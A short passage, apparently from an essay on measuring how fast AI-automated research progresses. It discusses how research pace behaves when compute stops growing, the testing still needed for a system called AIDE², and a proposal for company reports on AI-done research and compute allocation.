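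| Pace when research compute stops growing | Gains from extra trials level off | Pace can keep rising |

The first row needs careful reading because compute per unit of progress also rises as good ideas run out and falls when software makes each experiment more efficient. The second row avoids both problems because the system and the number of trials stay the same, and AIDE² still needs to be tested this way.

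Companies could collect all of this, and some of it may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reports on how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute. These reports would help show how many trials the company can run, but not how well it chooses them.
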